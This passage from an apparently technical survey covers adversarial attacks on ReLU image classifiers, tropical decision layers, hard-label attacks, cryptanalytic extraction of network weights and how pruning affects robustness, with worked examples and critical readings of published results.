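The penalty is a weighted sum of squared row lengths, so the shortest rows are the best choice whatever the weights are. If we ignore the bound ε2, the best ξ is therefore Aη times the transpose of x, divided by the squared length of x. Substituting it into the objective leaves

½‖η‖² + ½ Σj (uj² + vj²) (aj·η)² / ‖x‖².

The only remaining variable is η, subject only to the constraints of a standard targeted attack. The method is an ordinary search for a short η, with an added quadratic penalty on how much η changes the first layer's pre-activations.

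The bound ε2 hardly matters in practice. In the experiments ε2 is 1, and a typical MNIST image has a squared length of about 90, so the bound could exclude the best ξ only if η changed some pre-activation by about 90 or more. With pixel changes of at most 0.2, the absolute values of that neuron's weights would have to add up to at least 450.

Because of the penalty, the method generally misses the nearest adversarial example. From (2, −1), the method's best η is (−1.258, −0.484), which has length 1.348, while the true minimum is 1.342. The relative gap grows for shorter inputs because the penalty is divided by ‖x‖². The three-neuron network has no biases, so dividing an input by 10 also divides the true minimum by 10, but from (0.2, −0.1) the method's η is 11% longer than necessary. For an all-zero input, ξx is always zero, so the method can't use any η that changes a pre-activation.

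The penalty also includes neurons that have no effect on the label. In the example, it discourages changes to h2, which is inactive at both the start and the end. But like the generators' lengths, the penalty stays the same if a neuron's incoming weights grow and its outgoing weights shrink by the same factor.

### What the demonstrations found

Alfarra and colleagues first attacked four points in a two-input network with 50 hidden neurons. In each case the change in weights moved the boundary past the chosen point, and moving different parts of the boundary changed different edges of the hull.

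They then attacked MNIST images of the digits 5, 4, 1, 8 and 9, choosing five target classes for each. The 9, for example, became an 8, 4, 3, 2 or 1. They limited pixel changes to 0.1 for the digit 4 and 0.2 for the others. They show pictures of successful attacks but give no success rate and no comparison with other attacks. Changes of 0.1 are enough for ordinary attacks to fool ordinary MNIST networks on most images, although forcing a particular wrong label is harder than forcing any wrong label. Alfarra and colleagues say they offer a new perspective and do not aim to beat existing attacks. The reduction above supports this, since an attacker who wants the smallest change would do better to drop the penalty.

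### A last layer that measures distances

In an ordinary classifier, the last layer computes one affine function of the features, the outputs of the layer before it, for each class. Pasque, Teska and colleagues (2024), in *Tropical Decision Boundaries for Neural Networks Are Robust Against Adversarial Attacks*, replace it with a tropical embedding layer. For class j, with weights wj1, wj2 and so on, the layer computes

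zj = max over i of (xi + wji) − min over i of (xi + wji),

where x is now the feature vector. This is the tropical distance between x and the point −wj, which serves as the center of class j. The network predicts the class with the nearest center. Adding the same constant to every feature leaves all the distances unchanged.

With three features we can fix the third at 0 and draw the boundary in the plane. Suppose class 1 has its center at (0, 0, 0) and class 2 at (1, 3, 0). The points at equal distance from both form a path of five straight pieces:

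| Range of x1 | Boundary |
|---|---|
| below −1 | x2 = 1 |
| −1 to 0 | x2 = (3 + x1)/2 |
| 0 to 1 | x2 = 3/2 |
| 1 to 2 | x2 = 1 + x1/2 |
| above 2 | x2 = 2 |

(The general formula that Pasque and colleagues give for this case makes the boundary the single line x2 = 3/2. That cannot be right, because the distances from (5, 3/2, 0) to the two centers are 5 and 5.5.)

Such a boundary is called a tropical bisector. If two coordinates of the difference between the centers are equal, whole regions of points can be equally distant from both centers, but this practically never happens with random weights. An ordinary last layer gives each class a convex region in feature space, whereas the regions of a tropical layer need not be convex. If no such ties occur, they are star-shaped, which means the straight segment from a class's center to any point in its region stays inside the region. A ReLU network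 with a tropical layer is still piecewise-linear.

### The robustness it seemed to give

Pasque and colleagues compared networks that differed only in the last layer or in how they were trained. The table shows the percentage of MNIST test images that each network misclassified. SLIDE is a gradient attack for the 1-norm, and SPSA estimates the gradient of the loss from small random changes instead of computing it directly. Adversarial training used PGD examples in the infinity-norm.

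| Attack | Ordinary | Tropical | Ordinary, adversarially trained | Tropical, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| SLIDE, 1-norm radius 5.6 | 20.93 | 15.01 | 9.81 | 11.15 |
| PGD, 2-norm radius 2.8 | 36.39 | 27.59 | 15.34 | 12.37 |
| Carlini–Wagner, no radius limit | 99.25 | 5.97 | 99.55 | 22.38 |
| PGD, infinity-norm radius 0.1 | 16.44 | 8.74 | 3.19 | 3.21 |
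| SPSA, infinity-norm radius 0.1 | 30.33 | 3.91 | 2.94 | 2.77 |

The layer needs no extra weights, and training took 268 seconds instead of 253. On CIFAR-10, the tropical network also did better than the ordinary one against every attack. On SVHN, it did worse against both versions of PGD (75.17% versus 66.85% in the 2-norm) but far better against Carlini and Wagner's attack (42.20% versus 94.92%).

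The results for Carlini and Wagner's attack show that the attack failed, although they look like the strongest evidence for the tropical layer. The attack can change an image by any amount, so it should find an adversarial example for nearly every image. On the tropical MNIST network, it raised the error to only 5.97%, while PGD reached 27.59% with changes of length at most 2.8. Carlini and Wagner's attack therefore missed many adversarial examples that exist. It also produced a lower error than PGD on SVHN (42.20% against 75.17%) and CIFAR-10 (60.1% against 73.39%).

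PGD was probably too weak as well. On the ordinary MNIST network, SPSA raised the error to 30.33%, compared with 16.44% for PGD at the same radius, even though SPSA only estimates the gradients that PGD computes exactly. The PGD figures are therefore lower bounds on the true error, and possibly loose ones.

Adversarial training made the tropical network more robust against PGD, but the network's error under Carlini and Wagner's attack rose from 5.97% to 22.38%. Pasque and colleagues suggest that adversarial training cancels the effect of the tropical layer. A simpler explanation is that the training gave the attack more useful gradients.

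### Where the gradient vanishes

The likely cause, which Pasque and colleagues themselves point out, is that the attack's gradient can be zero. The tropical distance to a center depends on only two features at a time, those that attain the maximum and the minimum. Its slope is 1 in the first, −1 in the second and 0 in all the others. If the same two features determine the distances to both centers, the slopes cancel.

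In the example with centers (0, 0, 0) and (1, 3, 0), take the feature vector (3, −1, 0). Its distances to the centers are 4 and 6, so it is in class 1 with a margin of 2. Wherever x1 > 1 and x2 < 0, the distances are x1 − x2 and x1 − x2 + 2, so the margin is 2 and has no slope. In Carlini and Wagner's objective, only the term for the size of the change has a slope here, so the attack moves back toward the original input. Raising x2 from −1 to 2 would produce a tie, so the boundary is not especially far away.

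One standard way around this is to start from several random points, since at some of them, such as (3, 0.5, 0), the margin falls steadily as x2 rises. Another is to replace the maximum in the attacker's calculations with a smooth approximation, log(exp(x1) + exp(x2) + exp(x3)), and the minimum with a similar one. At (3, −1, 0) the smoothed margin has slopes of about −0.05, −0.27 and 0.32 in x1, x2 and x3, so the attacker raises x2 and lowers x3, which leads to the boundary.

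In *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks*, Grindstaff, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) attribute the earlier robustness to the use of attacks that rely on plain gradient descent and make no allowance for points where the tropical layer has no gradient. (Ruriko Yoshida is an author of both papers.) They designed a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack for this layer, and it succeeded more often in experiments with LeNet-5 on MNIST.

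They also proved an upper bound on the number of flat pieces in a tropical bisector. Each piece corresponds to a choice of four features, the ones that attain the maximum and the minimum in the distance to each of the two centers. With n features there are n²(n − 1)² such choices, but Grindstaff and colleagues show that many of them are impossible. If one center is at the origin and the other is at b, with all its coordinates different, the feature that attains the maximum in the distance to the origin must have a larger coordinate in b than the feature that attains the minimum. For the distance to b, the order is reversed. These two conditions alone rule out three quarters of the choices. For three features, 9 choices remain, and the example above uses five. For the 64 features in the MNIST network of Pasque and colleagues, about 4.1 million remain for each pair of classes, before the further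 restrictions in the paper. A boundary with many small pieces can send an attack that follows one local slope at a time in the wrong direction, but the boundary can still be close to the data.

### Testing a defense with attacks fitted to it

A failed attack gives no lower bound on the distance to the boundary. For an ordinary last layer, the failure of Carlini and Wagner's attack at least suggests that the boundary is far away, given years of experience with the attack. That experience doesn't carry over to a new layer, because the attack may have failed for a reason that an informed attacker could quickly remove. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described this problem in 2018 as "obfuscated gradients". Pasque and colleagues cite their paper, and included SPSA partly because it needs no gradient. But SPSA compares the loss at nearby points, here about 0.01 apart, and where the loss is flat these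 comparisons, like the gradient, give no information.

Some checks can be done without running a new attack. The error rate should approach 100% as the permitted distance grows, an attack with no distance limit should succeed at least as often as a limited one, and a gradient-free attack should rarely beat a gradient attack at the same radius. In the published tables, the attack with no distance limit succeeds less often than a limited one on all three datasets.

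The tropical layer is piecewise-linear, so the region searches from the previous section also apply to it. Within one linear region, the same features must attain each maximum and minimum, which adds 2(n − 1) inequalities per class, or 1,260 for 64 features and ten classes. If the margin is constant in a region, the search finds no boundary there and moves to the next region, so a zero gradient cannot stall it.

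The layer provides one robustness guarantee, but only against changes in the features. By the triangle inequality, moving the feature vector by a tropical distance r changes its distance to each center by at most r. If the margin is m, the predicted class therefore stays the same as long as the features move by less than m/2. But the earlier layers may turn a tiny change in the image into a large change in the features, and the tropical layer does not prevent this.

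The same gap affects a claim about transformers. In *Tropical Attention*, Hashemi, Teska and colleagues (2025) replace softmax attention with scores based on tropical distance and train small models on eleven algorithmic tasks, such as shortest-path and packing problems. On perturbed inputs, their model did best on ten of the eleven. On the subset-sum problem, its F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false answers) was 85%, against 2% and 3% for two softmax models. They cite as support the fact that tropical linear maps never increase tropical distances. However, their layer first takes the logarithm of its inputs, which can greatly magnify small changes. For example, raising an entry from 0.001 to 0.01 increases its logarithm by 2.3.

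The paper's main text describes the attack only as perturbing some of the input values, and mentions no attack designed for the maximum and minimum operations. The results tables have no scores for unperturbed inputs, so they do not show how much of each model's error the perturbations caused. The results are encouraging for noisy inputs but weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who knows how the layer works.

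## Attacks that see only the predicted label

Many services return only the predicted class, without scores, and keep the weights secret. With this hard-label access, most queries give an attacker almost no information, because the label typically changes only at or near the decision boundary (*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, 2025). But an attacker can locate the boundary as precisely as the input format allows, which is enough to find small adversarial changes and, with vastly more queries, to recover the weights of some small ReLU networks.

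### Adversarial inputs from labels

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) divides the usual attack into two stages. The attacker first reaches the decision boundary, then refines the direction to make the change to the input smaller. The first stage is an easy binary search. Given an input x and any input with a different label, the attacker repeatedly halves the segment between them and keeps the half whose ends have different labels. Twenty queries locate the crossing point to within about a millionth of the segment's length.

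The second stage needs the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to it. The attacker takes N small random steps from the boundary point, reverses those that end in the original class, and averages them. Along the normal, all the steps now point the same way and add up. In the other d − 1 directions they mostly cancel. If the boundary is flat and the steps are Gaussian, the sum has a length of about N√(2/π) along the normal and √(N(d − 1)) across it. Searching from x along this estimated direction therefore gives a change that is longer than the minimum by a factor of about

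√(1 + π(d − 1)/(2N)).

For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072, the factor is 7.0 for 100 queries, 2.4 for 1,000 and 1.2 for 10,000.

In the three-neuron network, take x = (2, −1) and the class 2 input (0, −3). Halving the segment between them gives the boundary point (1, −2), at distance 1.414 from x. The normal there is along (2, 1), and searching from x in the opposite direction reaches the boundary at (0.8, −1.6), at the minimum distance of 1.342. This change is shorter than DeepFool's, which has length 2, because the normal is taken at the boundary instead of in the region around x.

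A nearly flat boundary saves queries in two ways. The attacker can take long random steps, and so doesn't have to locate the starting point very precisely, and one estimate of the normal stays useful over a long distance. If the boundary bends sharply, long steps cross pieces with other normals, and the attacker has to estimate the normal again after every short move. Piecewise linearity alone does not help much, because the flat pieces can be tiny. The savings depend on neighboring pieces having similar normals, so that the boundary has low curvature at large scales.

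The Boundary Attack (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2018) was an early attack that used only the predicted label. HopSkipJump (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) estimates the boundary's normal from random steps, moves along it into the wrong class and then searches back toward the original image. GeoDA (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) relies more directly on the boundary being flat, because it searches from the original image along the estimated normal, as in the example above.

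Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 treats the attack as a search over rays from x for the direction in which the label first changes at the shortest distance. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) combines random directions with directions from surrogate models, whose weights the attacker knows. This can help because, by the formula above, random steps spread the queries over all d dimensions, while a surrogate's gradient may already point in roughly the right direction. *GuidedRay* (2026) addresses targeted attacks, which must produce a particular wrong label.

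### What a bend reveals about a neuron

The decision boundary of a ReLU network can bend only where a hidden neuron switches on or off. For example, the boundary x2 = max(0, x1) is horizontal to the left of the origin and diagonal to the right. The score difference x2 − max(0, x1) has gradient (0, 1) on the left and (−1, 1) on the right. Subtracting the second gradient from the first gives (1, 0), the weights of the neuron that switches at x1 = 0.

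An attacker who sees only labels can measure the directions of the two normals but not their lengths. The second slope could just as well be (−3, 3), which would make the difference (3, −2). From the bend, the attacker therefore learns only that the neuron's line passes through the origin. If the same neuron also bends the boundary with a third class at (0, 3), its line passes through both points, so the line is x1 = 0 and the weights lie along (1, 0).

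The same argument works in d dimensions. Two flat pieces of the boundary meet in an edge of dimension d − 2, which lies in the neuron's hyperplane of dimension d − 1. The hyperplane could still be rotated about this edge, but a second edge from the same neuron determines it. In three dimensions, this means finding a plane from two lines in it. Two unrelated lines in space almost never lie in a common plane, so the attacker can also test whether two bends come from the same neuron.

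A deeper neuron's cut is flat only in the space of the previous layer's outputs. Once the attacker knows the earlier layers, they can map each edge into that space and repeat the argument. The neuron's scale doesn't matter, but the attacker still has to find its sign, which determines the side of the cut where the neuron is active.

Labels do not always determine the weights. The boundary of the three-neuron network has a single bend, at the origin, where all three neurons switch. Another network with three neurons gives exactly the same labels:

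h1 = max(0, x1 + 2x2), h2 = max(0, −x1 − 2x2), h3 = max(0, x1 − x2)

f1 = h1 + h3, f2 = h2

Here f1 − f2 is the larger of x1 + 2x2 and 2x1 + x2, so class 2 again consists of the inputs where both expressions are negative. But the scores at (2, −3) are 5 and 4 instead of 2 and 1, so an attacker who sees scores can distinguish the networks with one query.

### Recovery from scores

An attacker who sees the scores can detect where a neuron switches on or off anywhere in the input space, because the output's slope changes there. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, look for these changes along long lines and fit a hyperplane at each one. If the slope changes everywhere on the hyperplane, the hyperplane belongs to a first-layer neuron. A later neuron's boundary bends where it crosses an earlier neuron's boundary, and they use the size of the bend to recover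 the weight between the two neurons.

They prove that this recovers every hidden layer up to the order and scale of its neurons, except in a measure-zero set of networks. The proof assumes that the cuts of all connected neurons intersect and that neighboring regions have different affine functions. In experiments, they recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers and most of the second layer of two-layer networks.

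Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treat a network's weights like the secret key of a cipher. They recovered a 100,480-parameter MNIST network (784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and one output) in under an hour with about 3 million queries, and no weight was off by more than about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹. On a network with ten inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons, their attack used about 65,000 queries and its largest error was 2⁻³⁶, compared with 4.2 million queries and an error of 2⁻¹² for Rolnick and Körding's method.

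The main weakness of the 2020 attack was that finding the signs could take exponential time. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) reduced this to polynomial time and demonstrated the method on a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters.

### The polynomial-time claim for labels

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presented the first attack that in theory recovers an equivalent network from labels alone. The attack needed exponential time to find the signs and was tested only on networks with tiny hidden layers. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024; presented at EUROCRYPT 2025) then claimed that both the number of queries and the running time could be polynomial.

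Their new method for finding signs starts at a bend and follows the boundary in both directions until a later neuron switches. On the target neuron's active side, its output also changes, so later neurons tend to change faster and the next bend tends to come sooner. A rough calculation suggests they change √2 times as fast on that side, and the measured average ratio was about 1.2. Single comparisons are often wrong, so the attack takes a vote over many bends. If each comparison is right 55% of the time, about 1,000 votes are enough for 99% confidence.

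Carlini and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 network with 3,072 inputs, three hidden layers of 256 neurons, a fourth hidden layer of 64, and 935,370 parameters. Finding the neurons' weights up to sign took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine, and the results were usually precise to at least 18 bits. Finding the signs took about 8.5 hours. All the signs were correct, although 13 neurons needed a second run.

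These times cover only part of a label-only attack. The program computed the boundary's normals from the network's weights instead of by querying it, and it assumed perfect knowledge of all earlier layers. The 16 hours also exclude the time needed to group the bends by neuron. Later layers can require millions of bends, and comparing all pairs of a million would have taken weeks. The experiment therefore shows that the individual steps work on a network of this size, but not that anyone could recover such a network through a label-only service.

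### Neurons that almost never switch

The polynomial-time claim assumes that an attacker can find bends for every neuron with a reasonable number of queries. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, dispute this assumption for deep networks. They trained 20-layer networks of width 256 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and measured how often each neuron was active on random Gaussian inputs. For the neurons in each layer that were least often active or least often inactive, the probability of that rare state fell roughly exponentially with depth.

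If a neuron is active with probability p, two random inputs put it in different states with probability 2p(1 − p). Among a million bends, the share produced by each neuron was roughly proportional to this probability, so a neuron that switches off for only one input in a billion will hardly ever produce a bend.

An attacker can leave out a neuron that is almost always inactive with little harm, but one that is almost always active affects every later layer. When Ito and colleagues left out one such neuron in the ninth layer, the error in the recovered tenth-layer weights leveled off instead of falling to zero as they used more bends.

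They solve this by merging the always-active neuron into the next layer, as in exact compression. The attacker then recovers the combined weights from bends that next-layer neurons cause. If several neurons are always active, the attacker recovers only the space spanned by their weight vectors, which is enough to reproduce the network's outputs while those neurons stay active. In tests with up to 13 such neurons in one layer, the recovered space was within an angle of about 10⁻⁸ of the true one. These tests assumed that the attacker could locate bends without error.

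Ito and colleagues' results seriously weaken the claim that an attacker can recover every weight in polynomial time, but they don't prove that exponentially many queries are necessary. The results are measurements on one type of network with one distribution of inputs, and an attacker could search for inputs that make a rare neuron switch. The remedy also doesn't rule out copying the network's behavior on nearly all inputs in polynomial time, which would be as useful to most attackers as recovering the exact weights.

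### Experiments in 2026

*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives two much faster ways to group bends by neuron. The first uses the fact that the weight vector of the neuron that causes a bend is a combination of the two normals there. If two bends come from the same neuron, both pairs of normals combine to give the same vector, so the four normals span only three dimensions instead of four. Checking four vectors is much faster than the earlier test, which compares whole edges with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The second method estimates the neuron's weight direction from each bend separately and compares the estimates. For 2,000 bends, it took about a minute, compared with 847 hours for the earlier method.

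They tested the methods on an MNIST network with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons, using only labels:

| Layer | Neurons recovered, up to sign | Queries | Hours | Hours with the earlier method | Largest weight error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 of 64 | 21 million | 0.05 | 0.92 | 2⁻⁴⁴ |
| 2 | 64 of 64 | 1.8 billion | 4.2 | about 1,480 (estimated) | 2⁻⁴¹ |
| 3 | 26 of 64 | 4.9 billion | 6.6 | about 1,080 (estimated, 25 neurons) | 2⁻³⁶ |

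Chen and colleagues stopped at 26 neurons in the third layer to keep the comparison practical. On the large CIFAR-10 network, they recovered the first layer in 6.4 hours and 238 of the second layer's 256 neurons in 4.2 hours, but they used the true gradients to find the bends. They recovered both convolutional layers of LeNet-5 with max-pooling from labels alone, in 12.7 hours with about 2.1 billion queries. The attack can combine bends from different neurons that use the same filter.

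*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) was the first paper to recover complete trained deep networks from labels alone. Its method finds each neuron's sign, meaning the side on which the neuron is active, without new queries. An active neuron adds a multiple of its weight vector to the boundary's normal, so the normal tends to be more closely aligned with that vector or its opposite on the active side. For example, the boundary x2 = max(0, x1) has one neuron, with weight vector (1, 0). The cosine between this vector and the normal is 0 on the left and −0.71 on the right, which correctly identifies the right as the active side.

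In deeper layers, the attack must first correct for how earlier layers stretch the space. On a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, it identified 506 of 510 signs correctly in the second to fifth layers, using 50 bends per neuron. The boundary-following method identified 337 correctly from the same bends. Both methods received exact weights and normals in this test.

The complete attacks were on much smaller networks, with 784 inputs and layers of 16 neurons. The times in the table cover only the recovery of weights up to sign, and the last column compares labels on 100,000 random Gaussian inputs:

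| Training data | Hidden layers | Queries | Time | Labels that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 25 seconds | 98.48% |
| MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 66 minutes | 99.95% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 2.5 minutes | 100.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 47 minutes | 99.74% |

Ito and colleagues recovered every neuron that was active on more than 1% of the random inputs. When the weight vectors were rescaled to length 1, each recovered hidden neuron's vector was within 9.34 × 10⁻⁶ of the true one. They name numerical errors and missing neurons as possible causes of the remaining disagreements. The four-layer MNIST network had no missing hidden neurons, so numerical errors are the likelier cause of its 1.5% disagreement. Agreement on random noise is also weak evidence of agreement on images, because a neuron that is almost always inactive on noise may be important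 for recognizing digits.

Carlini and colleagues have since added a complete label-only attack to the online version of their paper. It targets an untrained network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. The weight matrices are orthogonal, and the biases make every neuron active on about half of the sampled inputs. Ito and colleagues argue that this setup makes the signs unusually easy to find, so the result is weak evidence about trained networks.

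### Why these attacks remain limited

The number of queries is the most obvious obstacle. The 2020 attack that used scores needed about 30 queries per parameter. The label-only attacks needed about 390,000 per parameter on the network with four hidden layers and 7.5 million per parameter on the one with six. Each network has only about 14,000 parameters, but a service that answered 1,000 queries per second would take two months to answer the queries for the first and more than three years for the second.

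Almost all these queries are used to find bends, at about 265,000 queries per bend. Measuring a normal takes a separate search for almost every input coordinate, so the number of queries grows with the size of the input. At the same rate per coordinate, finding a million bends in the large CIFAR-10 network would take about a trillion queries. An attacker who only wants to fool a classifier therefore has little reason to recover its weights first, since thousands of queries may be enough to find an adversarial example.

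The attacks also assume that the service accepts arbitrary real-valued inputs and computes with high precision. An ordinary image file allows only 256 values per pixel, so the smallest change is about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the ordinary MNIST network that Lee and colleagues measured, the median distance from an image to the edge of its linear region was 0.0006, less than a sixth of that change. An attacker limited to such inputs could not separate neighboring bends or accurately measure the normals between them. A defender can also add noise to the outputs, which Rolnick and Körding say would defeat their method.

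Even with unrestricted inputs, errors grow from layer to layer, because the attacker uses the recovered layers to analyze the next one. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the largest error grew almost 300-fold between the first and third layers. The attacker can reduce its own rounding errors by using more precise arithmetic, but it cannot remove those in the network's calculations.

Most of these attacks also assume that the attacker knows the architecture, though *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) studies convolutional networks without this assumption. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov considered piecewise linearity the only essential assumption of their attack. A network with GELU activations has no sharp bends, so the methods described here do not apply to it directly. But at CRYPTO 2026, Asselineau, Derbez, Fouque and Minaud presented a separate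 attack that extracts the weights of networks with non-linear activations.

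## What pruning does to adversarial robustness

A pruned network can give every test input the same label as before and still be easier to attack. This happens in the merged three-neuron network, where one neuron replaces h1 and h2 and the boundary becomes the straight line x1 + x2 = 0. The table gives the 2-norm distance from three inputs to the boundary:

| Input | Label before and after | Distance before | Distance after |
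|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 1 | 1.342 | 0.707 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 2.236 | 2.121 |
| (−1, −1) | 2 | 1.342 | 1.414 |

If these labels are correct, both networks have a test accuracy of 100%. Before the merge, no change of length 1 to an input could alter any of the three labels, but afterward such a change can alter the label of (2, −1). Test accuracy does not reflect this difference because it depends only on which side of the boundary each input lies. The merge enlarged class 2's region, so it cannot have brought the boundary closer to inputs already in class 2 or moved it farther from inputs that stayed in class 1.

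Exact compression cannot reduce adversarial robustness inside the permitted domain, because it leaves the scores unchanged for every input an attacker may submit. On the square where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, exact compression reduced the network to f1 = x1 + x2 and f2 = 0. In either network, an attacker who starts at (1, 0) and must stay in the square can reach the decision boundary only at the origin, a distance of 1 away. An attacker who can leave the square reaches the boundary after a distance of 0.894 in the original network and 0.707 in the compressed one.

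### What attacks find

*Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) surveys 26 methods that try to preserve robustness while pruning. It tests networks from the 11 methods with available code against AutoAttack, at an infinity-norm radius of 8/255. The table shows some of the results for ResNet18. HARP learns how much to prune from each layer, and PwoA trains the pruned network to imitate the robust original.

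| Data | Method | Weights kept | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Unpruned | 100% | 81.30% | 49.48% |
| CIFAR-10 | HARP | 10% | 83.38% | 45.40% |
| CIFAR-10 | HARP | 1% | 83.11% | 45.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | PwoA | 5% | 82.58% | 41.25% |
| SVHN | Unpruned | 100% | 90.70% | 42.08% |
| SVHN | HARP | 5% | 92.75% | 45.95% |
| SVHN | HARP | 1% | 93.38% | 34.42% |

Judged by ordinary accuracy, every pruned network in the table is better than the original. Under attack, all but one are worse.

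On CIFAR-10, HARP's results are almost the same with 10% and 1% of the weights, so the loss of four points may come largely from the extra training after pruning rather than from the missing weights. Training the unpruned network for equally long would test this.

Weak attacks can hide losses of this size. Several of the original papers used PGD, and their figures were often a few points higher than those from AutoAttack. The gap was 6.4 points for one network, although some of these comparisons involve slightly different sparsities. Among the pruning methods, HARP was the most robust at small perturbation radii, FlyingBird near 8/255, and HYDRA at larger radii.

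Moderate pruning seems not to harm robustness on easy tasks. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) trained a small convolutional network on adversarial MNIST images, removed up to 80% of its weights, smallest first, and retrained it. Accuracy under PGD at radius 0.3 was 91.2% without pruning, 91.3% to 92.3% with 20% to 60% of the weights removed, and 89.6% with 80% removed. These differences are about as large as the variation between their five runs. When they set 40% of the unpruned network's weights to zero at random, without retraining, average accuracy fell to 60.5% and varied widely between runs. In *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology*, Sulyok, Palla and colleagues (2026) also report that a network stays robust on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST when its three layers each keep 1% of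 their connections and rewire them during training.

Some papers report that pruning makes networks more robust. Jordao and Pedrini (2021), in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, found this after removing filters or layers from convolutional networks trained without adversarial images. Piras and colleagues criticize such evidence when it comes from FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step and can easily miss adversarial examples. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) also used PGD, which takes multiple steps, and its network with 80% of the weights removed outperformed an unpruned one at nearly every attack strength on two image datasets. But the pruned network was trained with the paper's own method and the unpruned one with ordinary training, so sparsity was not the only difference between them.

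### Why smaller weights don't guarantee a larger distance

In theory, pruning should help, because setting weights to zero lowers the usual upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant, the maximum rate at which its output can change. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) uses this to prove that pruning alone can only improve certified robustness in reinforcement learning, where a network chooses actions. In its experiments with simulated robots, however, robustness on one task rose only until about 40% of the weights were gone, after which performance without attacks deteriorated. On another task, robustness collapsed beyond 50%.

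For a classifier, the distance to the boundary depends on both the margin and the slope. The guaranteed radius is the margin divided by the steepest slope. Merging h1 and h2 lowers the steepest slope of f1 − f2 from √5 to √2, which alone would enlarge the radius. But at (2, −1) the merge also halves the margin, from 2 to 1, so the radius falls from 0.894 to 0.707. A network with no weights left has a slope of zero, so no perturbation changes its output, but it gives every input the same label.

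### Choosing weights by their effect on robustness

Magnitude pruning ignores robustness when it decides which weights to remove. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, let the robust training loss decide:

1. Train the full network with a robust method, such as training on adversarial examples.
2. Give every weight an importance score, initially proportional to the weight itself, with a separate scale for each layer.
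3. Hold the weights fixed and train the scores. Each step computes the robust loss using only the weights with the largest scores, but updates all the scores, so an excluded weight can return.
4. Remove the weights with the smallest scores, and train the rest again with the robust loss.

The table compares this with magnitude pruning for VGG16 on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy, then accuracy under PGD at radius 8/255. The unpruned network had 82.7% ordinary accuracy and 51.9% under PGD.

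| Weights kept | Magnitude pruning | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78.8%, 47.7% | 80.5%, 49.5% |
| 5% | 76.7%, 45.2% | 78.9%, 48.7% |
| 1% | 63.2%, 34.1% | 73.2%, 41.7% |

HYDRA reduces the damage but does not prevent it. On ImageNet, removing 95% of the weights still lowered accuracy under attack from 32.0% to 21.4%. The initial scores also matter greatly. With random initial scores, HYDRA did worse than magnitude pruning when 10% or 5% of the weights were kept.

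Sehwag and colleagues started with a normally trained network that had 0% accuracy under attack. They found a subset of half its weights that reached 43.5% with the weights' values unchanged. The choice of which weights to keep can therefore move the decision boundary a long way, which may improve or reduce robustness.

Varying the density between layers also improves robustness and takes much less computation. Piras and colleagues combined magnitude pruning with LAMP, a simple rule for setting these densities. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 39.69% to 42.19% with 10% of the weights kept, and from 30.04% to 36.98% with 1% kept. Some of the elaborate methods did worse.

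### Certified accuracy can rise while robustness falls

The share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every permitted change is at most its accuracy under attack and at least its certified share, which counts only images for which a proof is found within a time limit. Pruning can raise the certified share just by making proofs easier to find.

Pruning makes robustness easier to verify mainly by helping to make neurons stable, meaning that their pre-activations cannot change sign within the permitted radius. Each neuron that becomes stable can halve the number of cases a verifier has to consider. Suppose a neuron has 100 incoming weights of size 0.1, and each input to it can vary by 0.05 in either direction. By interval arithmetic, its pre-activation can then change by up to 0.5 in either direction, so a pre-activation of 0.3 might change sign. If pruning leaves 20 of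 those weights and the pre-activation is still 0.3, it can change by at most 0.1, so the neuron is provably active.

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, measured how pruning affects certified robustness on MNIST at radius 0.1. For a network trained on adversarial examples, a mixed-integer verifier certified 19% of images as robust when given an hour per image. An L1 penalty raised this to 82.17% with only two minutes per image, and setting weights below 0.001 to zero raised it to 89.13%. They then replaced the output of each neuron active on fewer than 10% of training images with zero, and the output of each neuron inactive on fewer than 10% with its pre-activation. This raised the certified share to 91.58%, and test accuracy had fallen only from 99.17% to 98.94%.

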